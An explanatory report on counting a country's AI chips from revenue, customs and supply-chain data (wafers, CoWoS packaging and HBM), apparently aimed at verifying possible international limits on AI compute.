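# Counting a country's AI chips from production and supply-chain data

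## What is being counted, and why?

AI chips are processors for training and running AI models in data centres. Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, are the best known, and Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design others. The largest AI systems need many thousands of these chips, so the number in a country is a rough measure of how much AI that country can develop and run. Research groups and governments estimate this number using factory output, company accounts, customs records and press reports.

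These estimates could help verify an agreement to limit AI chips. Two states that made such an agreement would each need a way to check the other's total without relying on its word, since a state that meant to cheat would leave its hidden chips out of any declaration. Supply data might provide an independent check, because the chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and the industry is unusually concentrated. The research institute Epoch AI notes in *What you need to know about AI chips* that a single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them.

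As of late November 2026, no public agreement limits how many AI chips a state may hold. In September the United States and China agreed to start a dialogue on AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The official texts, partly reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), cover an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Two months later the channel was still not operational, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The supply chain accord commits ten countries to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, and it too has no reported ceiling on chips. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the reported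 result was an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that involve AI, but no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

American export controls restrict which chips sellers may ship to China, but they don't cap how many chips China holds or makes. Caps on the number of chips have so far only been proposed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the restrictions on advanced chips would continue, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), though Washington has licensed some sales. The controls already give outsiders a reason to count chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, points out that without a credible figure nobody can tell how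 well the controls work.

### From wafer to data centre

An Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, passes through several companies before it is used. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides the manufacturing process into design, fabrication and packaging. Nvidia designs the H100. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates it by printing the circuits on a silicon wafer and cutting the wafer into pieces called dies. The H100 has one large logic die, which performs the arithmetic.

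Ordinary memory cannot supply data to the logic die fast enough, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies made by SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the logic die and the HBM stacks in one unit, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's version is CoWoS. The H100 has six stacks around its logic die, but Nvidia enables only five in the common versions, so counting the stacks in a photograph would overstate the chip's usable memory by a fifth.

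Contract manufacturers mount the finished chips on boards and build the boards into servers, which data-centre operators install in racks. Ownership is also concentrated in a few firms. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The supply chain is easiest to observe at packaging and memory. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon consumed over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply by value in 2025. Someone with access to TSMC's packaging records and the accounts of three memory makers could in principle bound the output of nearly every non-Chinese designer. But Huawei's Ascend chips increasingly rely on factories in China, whose records outsiders cannot see.

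No single government controls the whole chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides it into 14 layers and 137 elements and separates where firms have their headquarters from where production happens. Swiss companies hold nine of the recorded positions, while Switzerland hosts one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam hosts four, including contract chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a headquarters nor a production site by itself establishes government control. The distinction matters for verification because the government that hosts a factory can let inspectors in, but the company's books may be in another country.

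### H100-equivalents and the H20

A plain tally of chips would treat a 2020 model and a 2026 model as equal. Analysts therefore convert chips to H100-equivalents (H100e), which express computing capacity as a number of H100s with the same rated speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimates, takes each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, divides it by the H100's, and multiplies by the number of chips:

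*H100e = Σ (number of chips of type i) × (rated 8-bit speed of type i ÷ rated 8-bit speed of the H100)*

Google's seventh-generation TPU has about 2.3 times the H100's rated speed, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI compares speeds in 8-bit arithmetic because AI companies now use it widely to train and run models. Another number format would seldom change the ratios much, because halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's peak speed.

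The conversion can change a country's total drastically. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, estimated how many foreign AI chips Chinese buyers had purchased legally:

| Chip | Number bought (estimate) | Rated speed, H100 = 1 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 0.32 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 0.32 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 1.00 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
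| AMD MI250X | 3,000 | 0.19 | 600 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 0.66 | 21,500 |
| **Total** | **1,966,000** | | **463,000** |

The H20 makes up three quarters of the chips but less than half of the H100e. Nvidia designed it for China after Washington tightened its export controls in October 2023. Its rated speed is only about 15% of that of its contemporary, the H200, but its memory is very fast. That combination suits inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. To produce each new word or fragment of a word, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. ChinaTalk judges the H20 arguably better than the H100 at inference. If each H20 counted as one full H100, China's legal purchases would come to about 1.7 million H100e, nearly four times the figure in the table. That count would be too generous for training, where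 arithmetic matters more, but it shows how much the total depends on the unit.

Epoch AI has since built a measure that compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as on arithmetic (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit speed (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). A Russian news article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), describes the assumed workload, in which each request has a context of 262,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process) already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. On this workload, one of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips has eight times the capacity of an H200. But when Epoch AI checked the measure against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 handled only about half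 the predicted load. One reason to keep H100e is that it rests on published specifications that nobody disputes.

Chip designers could also design around a legal limit in H100e, as Nvidia has done twice with export controls. After the October 2022 controls set thresholds for arithmetic speed and for the speed of connections between chips, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its chips with slower connections but almost the same arithmetic speed. It released the H20 after the rules on arithmetic speed tightened. A total can be recalculated in a different unit only if the count recorded each chip model separately before converting to H100e.

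### In the country, owned by its firms, or rented abroad

"China's chips" may mean the chips in China, the chips that Chinese companies own anywhere, or the chips that Chinese companies can use, including those they rent over the internet. If a Chinese company rents 10,000 chips from a Singaporean firm's data centre in Malaysia, those chips count as Malaysia's by location, Singapore's by ownership and China's by use.

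Published figures use different definitions. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* groups chips by the company that bought them. Its "China" category covers sales to companies based in the People's Republic, excluding smuggled chips, and does not imply government ownership. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) added separate estimates of who uses the capacity. ChinaTalk counts both the chips inside China and those that Chinese firms access remotely, and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval (the range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value) of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It considers remote access one of the larger and least certain parts of that total.

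Territory is the most workable basis for checking an agreement, because customs officers record goods that cross a border and inspectors can visit a building, while a rental contract may leave no public trace. The term *chip stock* here therefore means all working AI chips in a state's territory on a given date, with chips that its firms own or rent abroad counted separately. A serious agreement would also need some rule about foreign data centres, since a state that had reached its territorial limit could rent more chips abroad.

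### The balance

Once the territory and the date are fixed, the chip stock follows from simple bookkeeping:

*stock = opening stock + production + legal imports + smuggled imports − exports − attrition*

Attrition is the loss of chips through failure, retirement or destruction. Production means finished chips, so the stock excludes dies that a manufacturer has stored but not yet packaged, although these can quickly be packaged and added. The stock includes chips in warehouses, even if no data centre has switched them on.

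Some terms are much easier to see than others. ChinaTalk is most confident about legal imports, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue, and least confident about smuggling and remote access. How much each term matters also changes over time. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips more than two years old make up only about 9% of the total (1 ÷ 3.3²). A large error about 2021 chips therefore has little effect on an estimate for 2026, and early failures have also had little effect so far. Errors about old chips and early failures both matter more as growth slows. The capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If total capacity grew at that pace, chips more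 than two years old would make up 16%.

Stocks are also harder to estimate for countries that re-export most of the chips they import. If a country imports a million chips and re-exports 950,000, its stock grows by 50,000. But a 5% error in the import figure alone is also 50,000, enough to double the estimate or reduce it to zero. This is less of a problem for China, because few AI chips leave the country.

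### World totals and national shares

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average power use of New York City. ChinaTalk later cited an Epoch AI total of 20 million. Both figures are out of date, because Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. If 15 million was right for the end of 2025, and 8-bit capacity continued to grow 2.6-fold per year, the total had reached about 24 million by mid-2026.

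These Epoch AI totals count chips delivered, including any that have since failed or been retired. They cover five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), so they exclude smaller Chinese makers such as Cambricon. The records begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others.

Epoch AI published the best current figures for individual countries in October 2026, based on customs and production records. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The method relies on nearly all advanced AI chips being packaged in Taiwan, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The American share of new capacity rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the investor newsletter Banyan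 Hill's *Chart of the Week*, which relays the same data. The 72% share since 2022 describes where the compute is located, which is different from the 71% that five American companies own, since those companies run data centres in many countries.

China's share is quite different when measured by number of chips, at about 18%. Together, the two figures imply that the average AI chip that reached China had roughly half the rated speed of the average chip elsewhere, as one would expect given the H20.

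The 10% share is uncertain. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e would be 14% of a world total of 20 million, but it includes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, so it may be consistent with the 10%. Federal Reserve staff (2026) instead used Epoch AI's data on verified computing clusters, and treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound because coverage is thin and the country's infrastructure is opaque. ChinaTalk claims only to be right within an order of magnitude, although it also published a separate estimate, based on the computing power Chinese models need for training and use, that came out almost the same. Even for the chip designers that publish the most data, most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for sales have an upper end about twice the lower end.

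## How are sales figures turned into chip counts?

Chip designers report their revenue every quarter but seldom say how many chips they sold, so Epoch AI works backwards from money to units. It has the most confidence in its figures for Nvidia, whose chips provide over 60% of the computing capacity in its sales database, and the least in those for Amazon. For each Nvidia model the estimate is a division:

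*chips sold = (compute revenue × share earned by that model) ÷ average price per chip*

Nvidia's accounts supply the revenue. The share comes mostly from remarks by its executives, and the price from press reports and analysts.

### One quarter of Nvidia sales

Nvidia's data-centre revenue has two parts, compute and networking. Networking means the cables and switches that connect chips, so Epoch AI leaves it out. Compute revenue also includes a little software and rented cloud capacity, so Epoch AI treats 95–99% of it as hardware.

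NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $51.2 billion for the quarter that ended on 26 October 2025. Compute accounted for $43.0 billion of this, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. If 97% of compute revenue came from hardware, there is $41.7 billion to divide among the chip models.

Nvidia doesn't regularly break down its sales by model, but its executives give some figures when they discuss results with investors. The H100 and H200 are from the Hopper generation, which earned only about $2 billion in this quarter, and the H20 earned about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call. The other $39.7 billion came from Blackwell, which followed Hopper in late 2024. Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips in systems called GB200 and GB300, which combine B200 or B300 chips with Nvidia's own central processors. The GB300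 accounted for roughly two-thirds of Blackwell revenue, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q3 FY 2026*.

Epoch AI gives each model a low and a high price and takes the geometric mean as the middle value. With those prices, the quarter works out as follows:

| Model | Revenue | Price range | Chips at the middle price | Chips across the price range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | $26.5 billion | $38,000–49,000 | 613,000 | 540,000–696,000 |
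| GB200 | $13.2 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 355,000 | 315,000–401,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $2 billion | $22,000–30,000 | 78,000 | 67,000–91,000 |
| H20 | $0.05 billion | $10,000–13,000 | 4,400 | 3,800–5,000 |
| **Total** | **$41.7 billion** | | **1.05 million** | **0.93–1.19 million** |

This result agrees with Epoch AI's estimate. Its January 2026 table lists about 277,000 Blackwell chips for the first 26 days of October. Epoch AI spreads each fiscal quarter's sales evenly over time, so the full 91-day quarter comes to about 968,000, the same as the two Blackwell rows above.

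The chip price is the least reliable input. Reported H100 prices range from $20,000 to $40,000, and many reports do not make clear whether they mean the chip alone or its share of a server. By one estimate, an eight-chip H100 server sold for about 38% more than its chips, so if Nvidia sold all its chips in complete servers, dividing revenue by the bare chip price would overstate the count by the same percentage. But Nvidia leaves most of the assembly to firms such as Dell and Supermicro. A 2023 estimate put Nvidia-built servers at about 20% of its data-centre revenue, which would mean that parts other than AI chips made up less than 10% of that revenue.

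Blackwell sales are harder to convert into chip counts because customers mostly buy the chips in racks of 72. Price estimates for a GB200 rack range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per chip, but some of that money counts as networking revenue or goes to other manufacturers. Epoch AI settled on $35,000–40,000 per chip, then widened the range to $33,000–42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

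### Nvidia's own totals

Nvidia has once given totals that can be used to check the method. In October 2025 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that the company had shipped four million Hopper chips for $100 billion, excluding China. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) reported that his presentation also gave a figure of six million Blackwell GPUs. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) gave the number as six million "units".

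Huang's slide gave a figure of six million Blackwell GPUs, but the small print explained that Nvidia now counted two GPUs per chip, one for each of its two large logic dies. The number of chips was therefore three million. Reading the headline figure as a chip count would have overstated the total by three million chips, or about 7.6 million H100 equivalents (H100e), half of Epoch AI's world total at the time.

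| Through October 2025, excluding China | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's disclosure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell chips | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| All chips | 6.8 million | 7 million | −2% |
| H100e | 10.7 million | 11.6 million | −7% |

The two errors nearly cancel in the number of chips, but less so in computing capacity, because each missing Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents.

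Rounding may explain the Hopper difference, since Huang could have called 4.3 million "four million". The revenue figures are further apart. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper, while Huang stated $100 billion. Some of the excess could come from server parts, software or the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip that Epoch AI leaves out. Epoch AI may also have attributed too little revenue to the generations before and after Hopper.

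Rounding cannot explain the Blackwell gap, because 2.54 million chips would contain about five million dies, and Huang said six million. Epoch AI may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. If its surplus of 300,000 Hopper chips comes from this error, the misassigned revenue is about $9 billion, enough for some 230,000 Blackwell chips, or half the gap. Epoch AI doubts that its revenue split is far off, because Nvidia's comments on the split were fairly specific.

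The other possible explanation for the gap is price. Nvidia sells the weaker B100, and some B200 and B300 chips outside the GB200 and GB300 systems, for less than Epoch AI assumes. By Epoch AI's figures, Blackwell had earned about $100 billion by October 2025. For three million chips, that is about $33,000 each, which is at the bottom of the price range for the GB200 and well below the range for the GB300. Lower prices alone could explain the gap only if nearly every buyer paid the lowest price that Epoch AI thinks plausible.

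The Hopper comparison is also a weaker test than it looks. According to the database's changelog, Epoch AI found in January 2026 that its code had been using higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Correcting the mistake raised the Hopper count further above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the count almost back to where it had been. This was a sensible use of new evidence, but it means Nvidia's figure helped set the Hopper estimate. Epoch AI describes no such adjustment for Blackwell, so the 15% miss there is probably a better guide to how the method performs when no official total exists.

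### Chips that no one sells on the open market

AMD, Nvidia's closest rival among companies that sell AI chips on the open market, reports a single data-centre revenue figure that combines its Instinct AI chips with ordinary server processors. It did disclose that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024. For the first quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that Instinct made up 35–45% of the $3.67 billion total, or $1.3–1.7 billion. Prices are also uncertain, with estimates for one model, the MI325X, ranging from $10,000 to $20,000. If AMD had sold only that model in the quarter, it could have sold between 65,000 and 170,000 chips.

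Google doesn't sell most of its TPUs, so their number has to be estimated from Broadcom's revenue. Google designs the chips for its own data centres and buys them from Broadcom, which handles the physical design and orders production from TSMC. In its 2024 fiscal year, Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors. Its executives have said that custom chips make up 65–70% of its AI semiconductor revenue, which gives $8–8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer, had spent about $1 billion, leaving $7–7.5 billion for Google.

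No market price exists to divide this by, so Epoch AI builds one. It adds up the cost of the logic die, the HBM, the packaging and the remaining parts, a calculation known as a bill of materials, and then allows for Broadcom's gross margin:

*price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)*

The seventh-generation TPU costs perhaps $5,000 to make. Google would pay $10,000 for it at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at 65%. Epoch AI considers that whole range plausible, and the choice of margin alone changes the estimated number of chips by about 40%. Epoch AI's middle value for the price is $12,000, and outside estimates run from $8,000 to $13,000.

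The mix of models matters even more, because Google's chips differ so much. A billion dollars would buy about 370,000 of the small TPU v5e, equal to 74,000 H100e, or 83,000 of the seventh generation, equal to 194,000 H100e. When Epoch AI revised its assumptions in January 2026, mainly to reflect faster switches from one generation to the next, its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5% and its estimate of their computing capacity by 36%. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are therefore wide. For the third quarter of 2025, they run from 461,000 to 638,000 for Nvidia's B300 and from 24,000 to 78,000 for the seventh-generation TPU.

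Broadcom's revenue has since become harder to divide because each new customer adds another unknown share. The company now also supplies TPUs for the AI company Anthropic, and its supply of custom chips to OpenAI and Meta is growing, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion of AI semiconductor revenue for a single quarter, more than in all of fiscal 2025.

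Amazon publishes no revenue from selling its Trainium chips, which it designs through a subsidiary and either uses itself or rents out. Epoch AI based its first estimate on two large data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic, assuming that they held about half of all Trainium2 chips. *Data on AI Chip Sales* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gave a range of two to three million by the end of 2025, with a central figure of 2.5 million. The database included a note that its compilers were "relatively confident" of more than two million.

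In February 2026 Amazon announced that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch AI's estimate had been about 1.8 times too high, and the disclosed number was well outside its stated range. Epoch cut its figure to match in March. Morgan Stanley had come closer with a forecast that 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips would be produced in 2025, based on the packaging capacity that TSMC had allocated to Amazon. You et al. cited this forecast but thought it looked too low.

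Amazon's disclosure also needs interpretation, because "landed" could mean delivered or in operation, and the figure may describe early February rather than the end of December. Epoch AI suggests an error of about 10% to account for these ambiguities. The disclosure still gives a more precise count than the one inferred for Google, but Amazon doesn't have to publish such a figure again.

### What a buyer could hide

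If a state secretly bought 100,000 GB300 chips, it would pay about $4.3 billion, perhaps through a company registered in a third country. Nvidia would record the sale like any other, and could keep it out of its revenue only by deceiving its auditors and shareholders. The chips would be counted in the world total, but the revenue figures would not show where they had gone.

An estimator might then subtract the chips of every known owner from the world total, but the remainder includes every error in the other figures. In its separate database of chip owners, for example, Epoch AI failed to subtract the cloud company Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category "Other". The mistake added about one million H100e, or 5% of the world total, until Epoch AI corrected it in April 2026. Two weeks later, Epoch AI added smuggled chips in China, which it estimated separately because no seller reports them.

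A hidden purchase of 100,000 chips would also be too small to notice, because it is about a tenth of the Blackwell chips Nvidia sold in the quarter worked through above, and the price range alone could cause a larger error. The Blackwell shortfall in the October 2025 check is about 1.2 million H100e, over 40% of ChinaTalk's estimate for all the AI computing capacity China can use.

Revenue gives a national count when a seller makes a model for one country. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, so H20 revenue comes from China. ChinaTalk's table of legal purchases lists 1,495,000 H20s, the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. If the price assumptions err in the same direction every quarter, the 90% interval is roughly 1.2 to 1.9 million. Reuters reported that analysts put 2024 shipments at about one million, close to Epoch AI's 963,000, though the analysts may also have divided revenue by an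 assumed price.

That advantage disappears when a country buys a model that sells everywhere, like the H200, for which Nvidia received a Chinese export licence in late 2025. Nvidia's forecasts are useful in that case. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that the company's outlook for the quarter to January 2027 assumes no data-centre compute revenue from China. Investors would expect Nvidia to explain a large legal sale that departed from this outlook.

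A state could also buy chips that the method doesn't count. Epoch AI leaves out Nvidia's gaming and workstation chips, some of which can do small-scale AI work, and several smaller designers that together probably hold less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. The method also counts a chip only once the seller has recorded the revenue. Epoch AI noted that Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, by the time its quarter ended in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Rubin earned nearly $20 billion in the following quarter, the first of production shipments. A count fixed to the end of July would have missed any Rubin chips that Nvidia had made but not yet sold.

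### Sellers without usable accounts

This method works only if the seller publishes its revenue and outsiders can learn the price. Huawei, which is not listed, provides neither for its Ascend chips, so Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates and warns users not to take its uncertainty intervals "too literally". Cambricon is also Chinese, but it is listed in Shanghai, and its 2025 annual report gives the number of units it made and sold, which Nvidia's quarterly results do not.

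A government that wanted to hide its stock of AI chips could end such reports. It could order a listed company to combine its AI chips with other products in the accounts, as AMD already does for commercial reasons, or have a state body place the orders at a price nobody else sees. The revenue might still appear somewhere, but without a price or a product split, dividing revenue by price would no longer give a chip count. The United States could do the same with Nvidia, although investors would notice and the government would have to explain why companies had stopped reporting figures they had published for years.

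## How do wafers, packaging and memory limit the number of chips?

Companies can merge their accounts or stop publishing them, but they can't make an AI chip without silicon, packaging and memory. An estimator can therefore count these inputs and work out how many chips they could have produced. Output can't exceed the smallest of three numbers:

*chips ≤ the smallest of: working logic dies ÷ dies per chip; packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield; HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip*

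Yield is the share of dies or finished chips that work. An estimate based on wafers, packaging and memory gives the maximum number of chips, and actual output will be lower if factories stand idle or use the same inputs for other products.

### Logic dies

Advanced factories print logic dies on round silicon wafers 300 mm across. *SIAM* (2021), a paper on accelerator design, estimates how many whole dies fit on a wafer of diameter D if each die has area A:

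*N = π × D × (D ÷ 4A − 1 ÷ √(2A))*

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim, which take up a larger share of the wafer as dies get larger.

NVIDIA gives the area of the H100's die as 814 mm². An outside analyst arrived at 822.88 mm² from a photograph, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA H100 Hopper GPU With 80GB HBM3 Gets Pictured*, which puts the difference down to scribe lines, the strips between dies where the saw cuts. Those strips take up room on the wafer, so the larger figure is the right one here:

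*N = π × 300 × (300 ÷ 3,292 − 1 ÷ √1,646) ≈ 63*

The wafer has enough area for 86 dies, but 23 of them are lost at the edge. Epoch AI also assumes that the outermost 3 mm is unusable, which lowers the count to about 60.

Some of those 60 dies will have defects. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a model of chip costs, uses a common formula for the share that have none:

*yield = (1 + defect density × die area ÷ c)^(−c)*

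The number c describes how defects cluster, with a low c meaning that they bunch together on a few dies and leave more of the others free of defects. Factories seldom publish their defect densities. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) gives 0.09 defects per square centimetre for TSMC's 7 nm process, which is a generation older than the one used for the H100. At that density, an H100 die would have 0.73 defects on average. With c = 3, about 52% of the dies, or 31 per wafer, would have no defects.

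The result depends heavily on the assumed defect density when a die is this large. *CATCH* (2025), another cost model, assumes 0.5 defects per square centimetre for the newer 3 nm process. At that density, only 8% of H100-sized dies would be flawless, or fewer than five per wafer.

But a die doesn't have to be flawless. The H100 die has 144 compute units, and Nvidia enables only 132 of them, or 114 in the version for ordinary server slots, so it can sell a die with a few broken units. Suppose the compute units covered 60% of the die and a defect there disabled at most one unit. Only defects in the other 40% would then ruin a die, and at the 7 nm defect density the yield would rise from 52% to about 76%. Epoch AI puts typical yields at 50–85%, which for the H100 means 30 to 51 usable dies per wafer. A ceiling should use the top of that range, because assuming too low a yield could put it below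 actual production.

*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) uses the same steps to convert a manufacturing budget into a number of working chips. The calculation can also be reversed to estimate how many wafers a given number of chips would need. A million H100s would need between 20,000 and 34,000 wafers, about 1% of the world's 2025 output of 5 nm-class wafers.

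### Packages and memory stacks

In CoWoS packaging, TSMC mounts the logic die and the HBM stacks on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring that is also cut from a 300 mm wafer. Epoch AI estimates the interposer's area by adding up the footprints of the die and the stacks, allowing 11 by 11 mm for each stack, and then calculates how many interposers fit on a wafer.

The H100's logic die sits between two columns of three memory stacks. If the die is as tall as a column, the parts cover about 33 by 47 mm. Allowing for gaps, the interposer might measure 35 by 49 mm, and a regular grid fits 28 of that size on a wafer with a 3 mm margin. The dies-per-wafer formula gives only 24, because it becomes less accurate as the pieces get larger. Both numbers are geometric estimates, and TSMC's real count may differ by a few.

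Epoch AI estimates that the CoWoS packaging used for the H100 has a yield of 95–99%, so a CoWoS wafer gives about 27 working H100s. A failed package also wastes the logic die and the memory inside it. Blackwell chips need larger interposers and a newer version of CoWoS with lower yields. If each of the B300's two dies is as large as the H100's and eight HBM stacks surround them, about 16 packages fit on a wafer.

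The memory limit is simpler to calculate if you know how many stacks the factories made. The H100 uses five stacks of 16 GB, so ten million stacks would be enough for at most two million H100s. If the sixth position on the package also holds a real stack, the limit falls to 1.67 million.

Memory makers don't publish stack counts, so Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars. It uses a figure of about $35 billion for the 2025 world market and calculates the value of the memory in chips by multiplying its capacity by a price per gigabyte.

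### The scarcest input

These figures are enough to calculate what the whole world's supply in 2025 could have made if every wafer and every stack had gone into a single model:

| Input | World supply in 2025 | Ceiling if all went into H100s | Ceiling if all went into B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm-class logic wafers | 2.4 million | 70–120 million | 33–55 million |
| CoWoS wafers | 600,000–690,000 | 16–19 million | 9–10 million |
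| HBM | $35 billion | 28–35 million | 7–9 million |

The supply figures come from Epoch AI. The memory row assumes $12–15 per gigabyte, Epoch AI's price range for an older type of HBM. The B300 uses newer memory that probably costs more, which would lower the B300's ceiling. The B300 column also assumes that 90% of packages work.

The scarcest input depends on which chips the factories are making. Packaging sets the lowest limit on production for the H100, while memory does for the B300, because a B300 has 3.6 times as much memory as an H100 but uses less than twice as much CoWoS wafer area.

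Logic wafer production gives a ceiling on the number of AI chips that is far too high to be useful. If the world had 15 million H100e at the end of 2025 and capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year, it added roughly 10 million during the year. The packaging ceiling for H100s is less than twice that, while the logic ceiling is at least seven times as high. Most advanced wafers go into phones, PCs and networking equipment, and the wafer count doesn't separate these from the wafers used for AI chips.

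Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, which by Epoch AI's first estimate took over 90% of CoWoS and HBM supply in 2025, used only about 12% of advanced logic output. Epoch AI's current methodology, with revised assumptions, gives about 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM and 10% of logic. If the mix of chips stays the same, the ceiling follows directly from these shares:

*ceiling ÷ actual output = 1 ÷ share of the input that AI chips use*

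An input of which AI chips use 87% gives a ceiling 15% above actual output. At 10%, the ceiling is ten times actual output.

The same shares limit how many chips could be missing from the sales estimates. About 13% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, or 84,000 wafers, didn't go to the four designers. That would have been enough to make about 2.3 million undeclared H100s, with nearly as much computing power as ChinaTalk's estimate for everything China can use. But some of the 13% was idle capacity, and some went to designers that Epoch AI doesn't track, such as Meta and Microsoft. Epoch AI calls this remainder a rough guide that also contains the errors in its other estimates. An inspector would have to account for those other customers before treating any of it as suspicious.

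The HBM supply that Epoch AI could not attribute to the four designers fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before American export controls took effect. The unattributed share was 36% in the last quarter of 2024 and fell to 15% in the following quarter, when the controls applied. The fall is stronger evidence of stockpiling than the 36%, because the share had been at least 32% all year. The dollar value of the unattributed supply rose sharply, but this was because the whole market was growing.

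Epoch AI's study converts the sales estimates described above into wafers and memory, so it carries over any error in them and is not an independent count of chips. It does test whether the sales estimates are physically possible. In 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions, the four designers' estimated use almost never exceeded the CoWoS supply for 2025, and it exceeded the HBM supply in about 5% of cases. Packaging data can also give a better estimate than sales data, as it did for Amazon's Trainium2.

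American export rules already call for this kind of arithmetic. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that companies selling H200s to China must certify that the sales won't divert manufacturing capacity from American customers. A million H200s, which use the same size of package as the H100, would take about 37,000 CoWoS wafers, or 6% of the 2025 supply. CNAS doubts that any company could credibly certify this, since all AI chips depend on the same factories.

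### Lags and inventories

Chips are sold weeks after their parts are made, so to compare sales with factory capacity, an estimator has to count each input in the period when it was used. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC completes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the sale, and that packaging, which uses up the HBM, happens about eight weeks before. Since a quarter has thirteen weeks, if a company sells a million chips between April and June, Epoch AI assigns 10/13 of the logic dies, or about 770,000, to the January–March quarter. For packaging and memory, it assigns two-thirds to the earlier quarter, rounded up from 8/13.

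When the industry is growing, ignoring the lag between production and sale makes the estimated maximum number of chips too high. CoWoS capacity was about 645,000 wafers in calendar 2025, but Epoch AI estimated that the chips sold that year drew on a supply of 580,000–625,000, because packaging for them began in late 2024, when capacity was smaller. Accounting for the lag also reduces the HBM supply from $35 billion to $31.6 billion. The length of the lags is uncertain. Epoch AI has used 16, 12 and 10 weeks for logic in different documents, and its current range is 8 to 14 weeks.

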